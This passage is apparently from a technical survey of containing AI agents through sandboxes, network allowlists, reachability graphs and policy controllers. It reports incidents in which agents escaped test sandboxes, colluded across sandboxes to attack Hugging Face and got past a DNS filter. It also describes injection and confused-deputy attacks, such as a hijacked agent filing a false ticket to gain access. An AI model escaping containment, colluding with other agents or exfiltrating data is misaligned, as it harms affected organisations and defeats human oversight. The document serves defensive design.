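Tony's access also makes it the most valuable agent to attack. Its planned allowlist includes every machine in the fleet and the cloud metadata address. The cloud provider's log of Tony's actions, which Tony cannot alter, would help someone investigate an attack but would not stop one. Maiti suggests that it might be safer to use an ordinary scanner, or separate systems for finding and fixing problems.

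The audit found misplaced secrets but did not test the four-layer design, which the paper calls the "current migration target". The audited agents ran on virtual machines, and the newest machine image filtered name lookups but had no gVisor, credential sidecar or egress allowlist for each agent. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, though its dated stages span 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March.

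The paper reports no attacks on the finished design either. Maiti says the design directly mitigates nine of the eleven cases, but the accompanying table supports only eight. Of the other three, one is partly mitigated, one is outside the design's scope, and one involved agents helping each other and needed no defence. Maiti, an executive at the healthcare company Commure and founder of the security firm nFactor, is assessing his own design. The paper is useful as a plan for combining the layers but gives little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker.

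### A scale from cooperative to structural

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a proxy setting to a separate virtual machine. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, an open project from March 2026, grades the difference from 0 to 4 according to how hard a barrier is to bypass. For network access, the scale works like this:

| Strength | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent has full network access |
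| 1 | Cooperative | A proxy setting that programs can ignore |
| 2 | Software-enforced | A separate proxy that receives all traffic, whatever the program's settings |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | A packet filter in the kernel or hypervisor |
| 4 | Structural | No network device in the sandbox |

A barrier with an override scores at most 1 for strength, however sophisticated it is. The taxonomy has a separate granularity score, from 0 to 3, for how finely a barrier can distinguish between requests. A sandbox with no network device gets 4 for strength but only 1 for granularity, because its network is off. A proxy that reads requests may get 2 for strength and 3 for granularity. The strongest barrier is not always usable, because an agent with no network device cannot call a remote model.

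The taxonomy scores seven layers separately: program isolation, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control of individual actions, and logging. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the announcement by its author, georgebuilds, gives the example of E2B, a cloud sandbox that scores 4 for isolation because it uses small virtual machines, but 1 for credentials because the agent can read them. georgebuilds considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials the most common arrangement, and says it gives a false sense of security.

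No product scores well on every layer, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the higher score for each layer. The combined score can be too high. If one product leaves a password in the agent's environment, the agent can still read it even when a second product protects other passwords.

The taxonomy also uses the scores to judge whether a system protects against particular threats. It counts data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. Cowork probably met this standard even before Anthropic changed its proxy, because it had a virtual machine, an egress proxy and credentials kept outside the sandbox. Yet it still followed the attacker's instructions and sent files out through an approved destination.

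TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, applies the scale to the environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Public disclosures contained too little detail to determine most of the scores. The article points out that the taxonomy has no score for what happens after containment fails, such as shutting an agent down, or for how quickly an alarm reaches a person. It adds that nearly all the published scores come from documentation rather than tests. The taxonomy's first version covers 26 products and is awaiting community review.

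### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic proposes a simpler test in a white paper on securing agents. According to *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review, the test is whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. The reasoning is that a human attacker may give up after a hundred failures, but an automated one can keep trying. Anthropic's announcement of the white paper, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), also warns of attacks that succeed through persistence.

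A summary by the blogger pratikdhanave lists rate limits, extra network hops and login codes sent by text message among the controls that only make an attack tedious. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* applies the test to networks and credentials. Dividing a network into segments makes it harder for an intruder to move around, while removing the path makes that movement impossible. Replacing a password regularly shortens the time a thief can use it, but a password kept away from the agent can't be stolen from it.

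The test doesn't always give a clear answer. The blogger's summary lists expiring tokens among the controls that hold, but by the alliance's reasoning an expiring token only shortens the attacker's opportunity. Even removing a path makes only some attacks impossible. If report-agent has no route to payroll but sales-db does, an attacker may still reach payroll through sales-db.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the question the most useful thing in the white paper. But its author doubts that automated attackers can keep trying forever, because he regularly reaches the usage limits on his own AI experiments and has to pay for more. Attackers have budgets too, so friction could still deter some of them.

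The average cost of a successful attack depends on the price of each attempt and its chance of success. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. If each attempt costs ten cents, a series of 100 costs $10 and works about one time in 20, so a success costs about $200 on average. An agent that can reach nothing valuable would not be worth attacking at that price, but customer records could easily be worth more. A control that raised the cost a thousandfold, to $200,000, would deter many more attackers, although the attack would still be possible. Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice the attack.

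### When the sandbox does not start

A strong barrier gives no protection if the agent can run without it. A system fails open if a fault leaves the agent running unprotected, and fails closed if the fault stops the agent.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents a system that fails open by default. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, runs AI agents as automated jobs. Each job normally starts inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which limits its access to files and sends its network requests through an allowlist. If the runtime is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the job logs a warning and runs anyway. The network rules then don't apply, so the agent can contact anything that the machine running the job can reach.

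An administrator can turn on a setting that makes the job fail instead, and individual projects cannot turn it off. But the setting only checks for a working command called `srt`. A project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. An agent with permission to edit those files could presumably replace the program before its next job. GitLab therefore also suggests restricting the job's traffic from outside the job, with a firewall on the host or a Kubernetes network rule, because these restrictions still work if the sandbox doesn't start.

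Even a working sandbox may allow more than its owner expects. GitLab's default allowlist includes `host.docker.internal`, the name containers use for their host, and administrators cannot remove it, so the agent may be able to reach services on the host. An optional list of recommended destinations includes every Amazon S3 storage bucket. An attacker can rent one, and GitLab warns that the list could let data out. Another optional setting opens all the host's Unix sockets.

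Companies have a practical reason to let systems fail open, since failing closed can stop work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an incident on 3 June in which a configuration change stopped agents from starting when the sandbox was on. The sandbox's proxy did not support WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open. Projects with the default set-up could not start new agent jobs until GitLab fixed the problem. An engineer with urgent work might have turned the sandbox off. Failing closed is easier to accept if the company tests sandbox changes on a few jobs first and has people available to repair faults quickly.

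### Testing the isolation from inside

Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment. Operators therefore can't assume that an environment is isolated because it is labelled "isolated" or because its configuration file looks right. Docker's documentation for its cloud sandboxes warns that the command for viewing a sandbox's policy doesn't show every rule that applies. It advises attempting a connection from inside the sandbox and then reading the log of network decisions.

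The operator should run the tests from the agent's own environment, with the same account and privileges, before giving the agent any real data:

| Attempt | Result if the isolation works |
|---|---|
| Connect to a permitted service | The connection succeeds |
| Connect directly to an outside server over IPv4, ignoring any proxy setting | The connection fails |
| Repeat this over IPv6 | The connection fails |
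| Look up a made-up name in a domain the operator owns | The domain's server receives no query |
| Request the cloud metadata address | No answer arrives |
| Connect to the host and to a neighbouring container | Both connections fail |
| Open Docker's socket, then write outside the workspace | Both attempts fail |

The first test matters because a broken network would pass most of the others. To test outside connections, the operator should use her own server and check its log as well, because an error inside the sandbox may mean only that the reply got lost, and data could still be leaving. If the agent can become root inside its sandbox, she should repeat the tests as root, because root may be able to change firewall rules there.

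The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* comes with a free program, ast-probe, that automates some of this work. It runs inside the sandbox, tries to get past each of the seven layers without damaging anything, and calculates the scores. If a direct connection gets around a proxy setting, for instance, the network layer scores 1. But the program can wrongly classify some virtual machines as unprotected, and it cannot detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox. Its network tests contact only well-known public servers, so a good score doesn't show that the company's payroll system is out of reach.

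A test covers one machine at one time. Maiti found that agents in the same fleet had different software versions and security settings, so the operator has to test every machine, and test again after each change to an image, allowlist or network. The operator should also test what happens when parts of the system fail. If the sandbox software is removed, the next job should fail to start. If the egress proxy is stopped and the agent can still contact a website that should be reachable only through the proxy, the agent has another route out.

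## How far an agent can get through the paths it is given

An agent limited to permitted paths can still reach the services at the other end, and if it takes over one of those services, it can use that service's own connections. It can also do harm without taking over a service, by using a permitted one in a way nobody intended.

### Direct and transitive reach

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. To model a network as one, an administrator draws a point for each agent and service, and an arrow from x to y if x may open a connection to y. An agent's direct reach is everything to which it has an arrow. Its transitive reach also includes whatever it could get to by following more arrows from there. If E is the set of arrows, then for agent a:

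direct reach = {s : (a, s) is in E}

transitive reach = {v : a chain of arrows in E leads from a to v}

Security engineers often call the second set the "blast radius". *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, mentions a similar definition, in which it is every resource a subject can access in a graph of permissions.

Consider a coding agent with paths to four services:

- The model interface writes to a log store.
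- The code repository sends new code to a build server. The build server fetches libraries from the package mirror and installs finished programs on a production server.
- The package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries, downloads new ones from the internet.
- The ticket system looks up customers in a database and emails them over the internet.

The agent's direct reach is four services. To find its transitive reach, the administrator follows the arrows one round at a time. The first round gives those four. The second adds the log store, the build server, the customer database and the internet, and the third adds the production server. No arrow leads anywhere new after that, so the agent's transitive reach is nine, counting the whole internet as one destination.

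She can reduce this total without changing the agent's own permissions, by restricting what the services may contact:

| Restriction on the services | Direct reach | Transitive reach | Is the internet included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| The mirror loses internet access | 4 | 9 | Yes, through the ticket system |
| The mirror and the ticket system lose internet access | 4 | 8 | No |
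| The ticket system also loses the customer database, and the build server loses the production server | 4 | 6 | No |

Each restriction makes some work harder. Someone has to bring new libraries to the mirror by another route, the ticket system can no longer email customers, and engineers have to install finished programs themselves. But an administrator who looked only at the agent's policy would see the same four permissions in every row, and might not notice which versions lead to the internet.

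### What segmentation does to each kind of reach

Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, measured both kinds of reach in two real organisations that had divided their networks into small groups of related programs, each with its own firewall rules. The researchers compared these divided networks with a flat network, in which every machine may connect to every other.

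| | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, flat network | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented network | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in permitted connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs joined by any chain | 5.6% | 27.3% |

At the university, an attacker who could take over one machine after another could still reach almost any machine from almost any other. Basta and colleagues attribute this to management services such as backups and name servers, which connect to nearly everything.

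Segmentation did make the chains longer, raising the average distance between two connected machines from one step to just over two. The researchers also scanned the university's machines for known flaws and worked out how an attacker could combine them. The number of shortest attack routes fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, but the estimated risk to the machines fell by only 20 per cent on average, because the flaws were still there.

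One of the four researchers works for ditno, which sells segmentation software. Their abstract reports improvements of 60 to 90 per cent, which leaves out the 20 per cent figure and the small falls in transitive reach. The comparison with a flat network also makes segmentation look more effective, since many organisations already have some internal firewalls.

Removing a few well-chosen connections can reduce reachability more than removing many at random. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) modelled users and the machines they could log in to. Splitting 15 per cent of these accesses between separate accounts, starting with the best-connected machines, cut reachability to nearly a third of its original value. This required extra accounts, which people may not want to use. Agents can switch accounts without inconvenience, so this may be easier to do for them.

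*PRISM* applies the same reasoning to an agent's tools. Two permission sets of the same size can differ greatly in security, because an attacker will choose whichever tool leads furthest. When it searches for roles, PRISM therefore penalises a large blast radius as well as a large number of tools.

### Adding probabilities

Transitive reach shows where an agent could get to, but not how likely it is to get there. To use the mirror's internet access, the coding agent would first have to take over the mirror. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of managing this within a year and the same chance with the ticket system, and the two are independent. It reaches the internet unless it fails at both:

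1 − 0.95² = 1 − 0.9025 = 9.75%

If the mirror loses its internet access, the chance falls to 5 per cent, even though the transitive reach is still nine. To reach the production server, the agent would have to take over the repository and then the build server. With a 5 per cent chance at each step, its chance of success would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. Longer chains are therefore worth having even where they barely change transitive reach.

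Small chances add up over many runs. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking over a service in each run, the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Twenty agents that each start ten runs a day would complete 1,000 runs in five days. To keep the chance over 1,000 runs below 1 per cent, the chance per run would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

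These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate because they depend on undiscovered flaws. Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as its models gain access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If the chance of a failure falls tenfold while the damage grows tenfold, the expected loss stays the same.

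### Shared flaws and shared findings

Multiplying these chances is valid only if they are independent. They may not be if two services use the same software library, because one flaw could expose both.

Suppose a single flaw, with a 5 per cent chance of existing, is the only way to take over either the mirror or the ticket system. The agent's chance of reaching the internet then falls from 9.75 to 5 per cent, since it no longer has two separate opportunities. But if the repository and the build server share a flaw in the same way, its chance of reaching the production server rises from 0.25 to 5 per cent. Running different software on each service therefore matters most where an agent has to get past several services in a row.

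Agents that pass on their findings also break the assumption. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation took over a service they had permission to use, inherited its wider access, and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. According to Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with METR, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes helped one another in this way, and 700 joined the attack.

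Sharing discoveries can make an unlikely takeover nearly certain. Suppose a takeover requires two discoveries, and an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each of them in any run. An agent working alone makes both in 0.01 per cent of runs, so the chance of a takeover in 1,000 runs is about 10 per cent. If agents leave notes for each other, one can make the first discovery and another can build on it to make the second, and the chance over the same 1,000 runs rises above 99.9 per cent.

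Sharing also increases the number of takeovers. With a 0.1 per cent chance per run, 1,000 separate runs produce one takeover on average. If every run after the first success can copy it, the average is about 368.

The runs may also share a reason to misbehave. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of its models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The average chance of misbehaviour per run can therefore be much lower than the chance for agents stuck on tasks they cannot solve.

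Instructions can lower the chance too. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products. In the earlier example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance over 1,000 runs from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. A prompt injection might override a system prompt, but it cannot restore a path that an administrator has removed.

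Agents in separate sandboxes are not isolated from each other if each can write to a service that the others read. An administrator can make the package mirror read-only for agents, but not the repository or the ticket system, because the coding agents need to write to both. Giving each team of agents its own copy of these two services would limit the sharing, but it would also mean maintaining more systems and doing more work to combine the results.

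### What the incident means for network design

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) observes that people usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it. They should also consider what the service itself can contact, because an agent that takes it over gains the same reach. The service in the OpenAI incident supplied software packages, and GitLab has four recommendations for such services:

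- Block the functions that a program downloading packages never needs, such as administration.
- Let the service contact only the registries from which it gets packages.
- Watch for unusual traffic, including connections that stay open, bulk data moving outwards and repeated requests for packages that don't exist.
- Treat any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it faced the internet.

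The second recommendation removes most, but not all, of the service's internet access. An attacker who controlled the mirror might still be able to send data to a registry, for instance by publishing a package. The last recommendation would take a lot of work, because it means repairing many internal services as urgently as public ones. GitLab reports no tests of these measures, but they follow directly from the graph.

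OpenAI's technical report describes similar changes. Technical controls now prohibit "direct or transitive Internet access" for high-risk workloads, which can use only a service that holds cached copies of internet material. These workloads run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so a fault in one layer should not open the other. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI has also added alarms for unusual traffic volumes.

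OpenAI has published no measurements of how well these changes work, and in September an agent in one of its training runs got past a DNS filter. The company says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though that is easier to achieve for an incident it has already studied.

Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, argues in SC Media that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. His company had presented seven cases in which restricted coding agents escaped their sandboxes through trusted software outside them. The coding agent's build server could cause the same problem because it runs whatever code arrives from the repository. The agent might get its own code running there without exploiting any flaw, and the 0.25 per cent estimate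 for the production server would then be far too low.

### Sending data through a permitted service

An agent can leak data while every service works as designed, as Claude did when it uploaded files from Cowork to an attacker's account. The coding agent could paste confidential code into a ticket, and the ticket system would email it to a customer.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains why ordinary tool permissions miss this. Permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which information it may put in each field, for what purpose or for which recipient. The agent already has the information for a legitimate reason, so no access check stops it.

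Narrower operations reduce what a path can carry. Instead of letting the agent write any email, the ticket system could let it choose one of ten standard replies. Each choice conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Leaking a 256-bit private key would therefore take at least 78 replies, whereas the agent could paste the whole key into one free-text email. But the agent can't answer an unusual question with a standard reply, and developers have to write a new operation whenever the agent's work changes. The service, or a proxy in front of it, has to enforce the restriction.

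Limits on volume are easier to set up because they don't require anyone to read the data. They work best when the agent's normal traffic goes mostly in one direction. The coding agent may need to download gigabytes from the package mirror but has little to send there, so a limit of one megabyte a day on uploads to the mirror should rarely interrupt it. The repository is harder to limit because the agent's job is to send code there, and a limit that allows a day's work will also let a private key through.

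A limit on each agent may still let a group send a lot of data. If 1,200 agents can each send 100 kilobytes a day, together they can send 120 megabytes. The administrator could set a shared limit of ten megabytes, but one misbehaving agent could then use up the allowance and stop the others from working.

### Combining permitted steps

Harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a confidential document, summarises it, drafts a message and sends it outside the company. A policy might allow each step, so checking the steps one at a time would not reveal the leak.

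An agent can share more data than the user intended even when no attacker is involved. *AgentRaft* (2026) examines agents that pass the output of one tool, such as a file reader, to another, such as an email sender. If a user asks an agent to email one figure from a report, it might attach the whole report. The number of risky combinations can grow faster than the number of tools. With six tools that read confidential data and four that send data out, an administrator has ten tools to review but 6 × 4 = 24 pairs.

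One remedy is to keep sensitive data away from tools that can send it out. Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling does this by preventing an agent from having all three of these properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things elsewhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) likewise allows an agent no more than two of them in a session. The programmer Simon Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta", as McKerchar notes in an article for the security company Sophos.

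The rule can prevent an agent from doing its main job. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's private inbox and sends replies, so it has all three properties. The bot could comply by drafting replies for the user to send herself, but then it would save her less time.

The rule also addresses only prompt injection. An overreaching agent with private data and outside access could leak the data without reading anything hostile, so a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes too far in labelling any two of the properties "Safe".

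Another remedy is a rule that covers the whole chain of steps. The *Five-Plane* architecture removes an agent's ability to send messages outside the company once it has read confidential material in the same session. Griffiths points to a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which the most serious action in a chain determines the controls for the whole chain. For example, if an agent's plan ends with an irreversible change to the production server, the whole plan gets the same scrutiny as that change.

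Chain rules can block useful work, as Noyan's bans on risky pairs of permissions did. An agent that has read one confidential ticket might be unable to send an unrelated bug report to a supplier. A rule that applies only within one session also fails if the agent saves confidential data to a file and opens the file in the next session.

Information-flow control can be more precise because it tracks the data instead of the session. *SPA* (2026, unrelated to single-packet authorisation), a paper about agents that remember earlier requests, describes two kinds of label. A confidentiality label limits who may receive a piece of information. An integrity label records how trustworthy the information is, so that text from a stranger cannot influence an action that requires trusted input. Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call and blocks the call if it would break the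 tool's policy.

SPA notes that CaMeL, a system that records where each value came from and who may receive it, gives guarantees that depend on correct and complete policies for individual tools, and someone has to write those policies. It is also hard to tell which parts of a model's input affected its answer. To be safe, the software may have to give the answer the strictest label of anything the model has read, and it will then block many of the same messages that a session rule would.

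Network controls cannot easily enforce such rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six locations for an enforcement point. Enforcement points close to the model can take the task and earlier steps into account, but an agent may find a way around them. Those close to the service are harder to bypass, but often receive only the credential sent with a request. The review, which draws on 89 sources, lists how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

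Human approval can cover the cases that fixed rules handle badly. In Karliner's example, an agent that reconciles invoices could read the records and propose corrections by itself, but would need separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that an approval request show the exact operation, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. If 20 agents each make three requests a day and a person spends two minutes reading each one, approvals take two hours of the working day.

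### Passing work to another agent

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. An agent can become one when another agent gives it work.

In the last row of the coding agent's table, the agent cannot reach the customer database or the internet. But suppose the company also has a support agent that reads tickets, looks up customers and emails them. The coding agent could write a ticket asking for a customer list to be emailed to a certain address, and the support agent might send it. No service has been compromised, and both agents have used only their own permissions.

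The graph of connections does not show this. Its arrow points from the support agent to the ticket system, because the agent opens the connection, but the influence runs from the tickets to the agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a second graph for influence between agents. It can have an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages create arrows in both directions, because a reply can contain instructions too. If the administrator adds the support agent and its influence arrow, the coding agent's transitive reach goes from six back to nine, because it now includes the support agent, the customer database and the internet.

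Parisel keeps only arrows whose weight is at or above a threshold that the organisation chooses. The weight comes from the furthest-apart pair of resources that the two agents use, and for each pair it is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the resources are, and D is the depth in the organisation of the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is the whole company, D is 0 and the weight is between 0.5 and 1. If it is one department, D is 1 and the weight is between 0.125 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore remove every arrow between agents that work only within the same department, even if one of them could trick another into leaking its customer records. Parisel leaves such cases to ordinary access controls. He illustrates the method with an example but does not test it, and he stresses that an arrow shows possible exposure rather than proven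 influence.

The usual remedy is to narrow an agent's authority each time it passes work to another agent. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that every request between agents identify the caller and carry less authority than the caller has. It also recommends that the receiving agent check its own policy before accepting the task and again before using a tool. Under these rules, a coding agent that isn't allowed to change the production server can't gain that permission by asking a deployment agent. But it also can't ask for a legitimate deployment unless someone grants that permission separately.

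Narrowing authority does not help with the ticket, because a ticket is text and carries no authority. The support agent's platform has to treat the ticket as untrusted input. Under Meta's rule, the support agent would have to give up access to either customer records or email while it reads tickets. *Authorization Architectures* cites research by Lee and colleagues in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent, so even an internal ticket from a well-behaved agent may contain text from an attacker.

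### Identity-based access or containment by location

Security engineers disagree about whether to prioritise identity-based access or containing machines by network location. Griffiths favours identity because it removes most of the possible connections before an attack begins. The company with 20 agents and 12 services, for example, kept only 69 of its 240 possible agent-service pairs. He adds that location is becoming less reliable as evidence that traffic can be trusted, since attackers can route theirs through compromised home devices.

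The argument for containment by location is that it still works after an agent or service with a valid identity has turned hostile. Suppose the coding agent and its services are in a closed zone with eight other machines and no way out. The agent could attack all 12 services and machines directly, but its transitive reach would also be 12 and would not include the internet. With identity rules alone, its direct reach is only four, but its transitive reach is nine and includes the internet. The closed zone is therefore safer if the main concern is stolen data, while the identity rules are safer if the main concern is a flaw in one of the eight other machines.

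A closed zone is also less convenient, because it has to contain a copy of everything the agent needs, and someone has to keep those copies up to date. It may suit a dangerous evaluation better than an office assistant that works with outside services all day.

No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches with AI agents. Basta and colleagues measured firewall rules for groups of programs, an approach that falls somewhere between the two. Even Griffiths thinks location-based controls are often the strongest for containment inside an environment.

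The two approaches also depend on each other. Even if an identity rule lets the package mirror contact only one registry, a firewall outside the mirror's machine must still block ordinary packets sent over the underlay, and that firewall is containment by location.

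## Failure and compromise of the system that grants the paths

An overlay's limits on agents all depend on its controller. Anyone who controls it can let any agent connect to any service, and the routers will build the new path like any other. Rose and colleagues put this danger first in NIST's list of threats to zero trust systems. They include mistakes as well as attacks, since an administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can accidentally disrupt the whole organisation.

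An agent may be able to change the policy without attacking the controller. Some companies store their network policy as text files in a code repository, and a build server applies each change to the controller. A coding agent can usually write to that repository. If its changes take effect without review, it can grant itself a path to payroll by editing one line. In the graph of connections, the link from the build server to the controller therefore puts every service on the overlay within the agent's transitive reach.

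### What an intruder gains from each part

An administrator's account is an attractive target because an intruder who controls it doesn't need a flaw in the software. The intruder can write a rule that covers every identity, tag a hijacked agent so that an existing rule covers it, or switch off posture checks. Administrators should therefore manage policy from a separate account, on a machine that no agent can use.

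Requiring two administrators to approve each change makes it harder for an intruder to alter the policy. Suppose a company has ten administrators, and each account has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised within a year. If any one administrator can change the policy, the chance that an intruder can change it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If every change needs two administrators, the intruder must compromise at least two accounts, and the chance falls to about 1.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that the accounts are compromised independently, which would be wrong if one malicious program infected all ten laptops. The protection also depends on the second administrator reading each change before approving it.

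An intruder who can use the certificate authority's private key can create identities. She could sign a certificate for her own key pair in the name of a finance agent, and a controller that accepts any certificate from that authority would give her the finance agent's paths. The policy would be unchanged, and the logs would show the agent's name. Like an agent's security chip, a hardware security module stops her from copying the key, but she can still request signatures while she controls the server. Many organisations therefore keep a root key offline and use it only to sign a second key for daily work. They can replace this second key after a break-in.

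Rose and colleagues point out that an intruder who can only read the policy store can still learn which accounts are most worth attacking. In the company with 20 agents, she would learn that only three have a path to the ledger. Rose and colleagues recommend giving the store the strictest access rules and opening it only to designated administrator accounts. Stored traffic records and network diagrams need similar protection.

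An attacker who can write to the policy store can open paths. Signing the policy limits this. Administrators sign each version on their own machines, and the routers reject any version without valid signatures, so control of the store is not enough to add a permission. The signature should also cover a version number, and routers should accept only a number higher than the last one they accepted. Otherwise, the attacker could reinstall an old policy that was too permissive. The agents' tags need the same protection. Tailscale has a related option called Tailnet Lock, which makes machines accept a new machine's key only if a trusted machine has signed it.

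A compromised router gives an attacker less power than a compromised controller. The router should carry only encrypted data, but it can leave a path open when ordered to close it. If it makes its own access decisions, as in OpenZiti's Connect-V2, it could presumably also admit an agent that the policy excludes. Services can limit the damage by authenticating callers themselves, and the most sensitive ones can have dedicated routers.

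Software updates can undo all of these defences at once. An intruder who gets malicious code into the supplier's build system can have it delivered to every controller and router with a valid signature. The supplier should require two people to approve each release, and its customers can install an update on a few routers first, although a well-hidden change might pass unnoticed. However, delaying updates leaves customers exposed to known flaws for longer, and security researchers have reported serious ones in commercial zero-trust access products.

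An organisation also needs a record that an intruder cannot alter. Rose and colleagues say it should log and audit every configuration change, but an intruder who takes over the controller can delete any log kept there. The controller and routers should each send their logs to a separate machine, run by different administrators, that accepts new entries and refuses deletions. An auditor can then compare the controller's logs with the routers' logs. If the routers carried a connection that no approved policy allowed, someone has probably tampered with the controller or a router.

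### Automated administrators

Rose and colleagues also warned in 2020 about software that administers a zero trust network in place of a person. They wrote that how such software should authenticate itself was an open issue. It might need only an API key where a human administrator would need multi-factor authentication, which could make it easier to impersonate. An attacker who can interact with the software might also trick it into granting access that the attacker could not get directly.

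Language models make this trick easier because they accept instructions in ordinary text. Suppose an operations agent reads support tickets and fixes access problems by editing the policy. A hijacked coding agent files a ticket falsely claiming that it has lost its path to the customer database and needs it back for an urgent repair. If the operations agent believes the ticket and adds the permission, it has acted as a confused deputy with power over the whole network.

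An organisation can reduce this risk by letting automated administrators remove paths but not create them. The operations agent could suspend an agent that behaved suspiciously within a second, and draft new permissions for two people to sign. An attacker who tricked it could cause an outage but not gain access. Outages are still harmful, and Rose and colleagues name mistaken decisions as the biggest risk of automating this work. They recommend regular retuning because software may treat harmless activity as an attack or miss a real one.

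### When the controller is unreachable

An attacker who can't take over the controller may still be able to cut it off by flooding it or the enforcement points with traffic, or by blocking only the traffic from one branch office. Rose and colleagues add that a cloud provider might take the controller offline by mistake. A working controller may also be unable to reach a service's gateway, in which case it approves a path but can't set it up.

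In most of the designs compared earlier, existing connections or rules survive the loss of the controller, but new permissions and revocations have to wait until it recovers. Agents that start during the outage usually can't obtain an identity, so on a platform that creates a new identity for every run, work would dwindle as runs ended, however long the existing permissions lasted.

The lifetime of a cached permission determines how an organisation trades an outage against stale access. Suppose 20 agents use access tokens that the routers can check without the controller. Each token lasts L minutes, and the agent's software renews it only when it expires. When the controller fails, the tokens' remaining lives are spread evenly between 0 and L. After t minutes, a share t/L of the agents have lost access, until all of them have at t = L. For an outage of 20 minutes, the results are:

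| Token lifetime | Agents that lose access | Longest that a hijacked agent keeps access if the controller stays offline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | About 13 | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | About 7 | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | Usually none | 24 hours |

If the outage is accidental, administrators can revoke a hijacked agent's access when the controller returns after 20 minutes, whatever the token's lifetime. An attacker who caused the outage will try to prolong it, so the last column is a better guide to deliberate outages. That column applies only if routers close live connections when a token expires, which an organisation should test.

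Renewing tokens early lets more agents keep access when the controller fails. If the software renews each 30-minute token after 15 minutes, every token has at least 15 minutes left when the failure begins. A 20-minute outage then cuts off only a third of the agents, about seven, instead of 13. The longest stale access is still 30 minutes, but the software makes twice as many renewal requests.

Lifetimes can also differ between services. A company might choose ten minutes for payroll and four hours for the package mirror. An agent that loses its path to a remote model can't choose any further steps, so a short lifetime on that path helps stop a hijacked agent, although programs it has already started may keep running. With a short lifetime, however, even a brief outage of the system that grants paths will stop every legitimate agent.

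Rose and colleagues suggest running the enforcement system in several places. If each of three controllers is unavailable 1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three are down at once for one millionth of the time, or about 30 seconds a year. But if each can grant paths alone and has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an intruder compromises at least one rises to about 3 per cent. Signed policy limits the damage, because no single controller can then write new rules. Extra controllers don't protect against a faulty configuration that reaches all of them.

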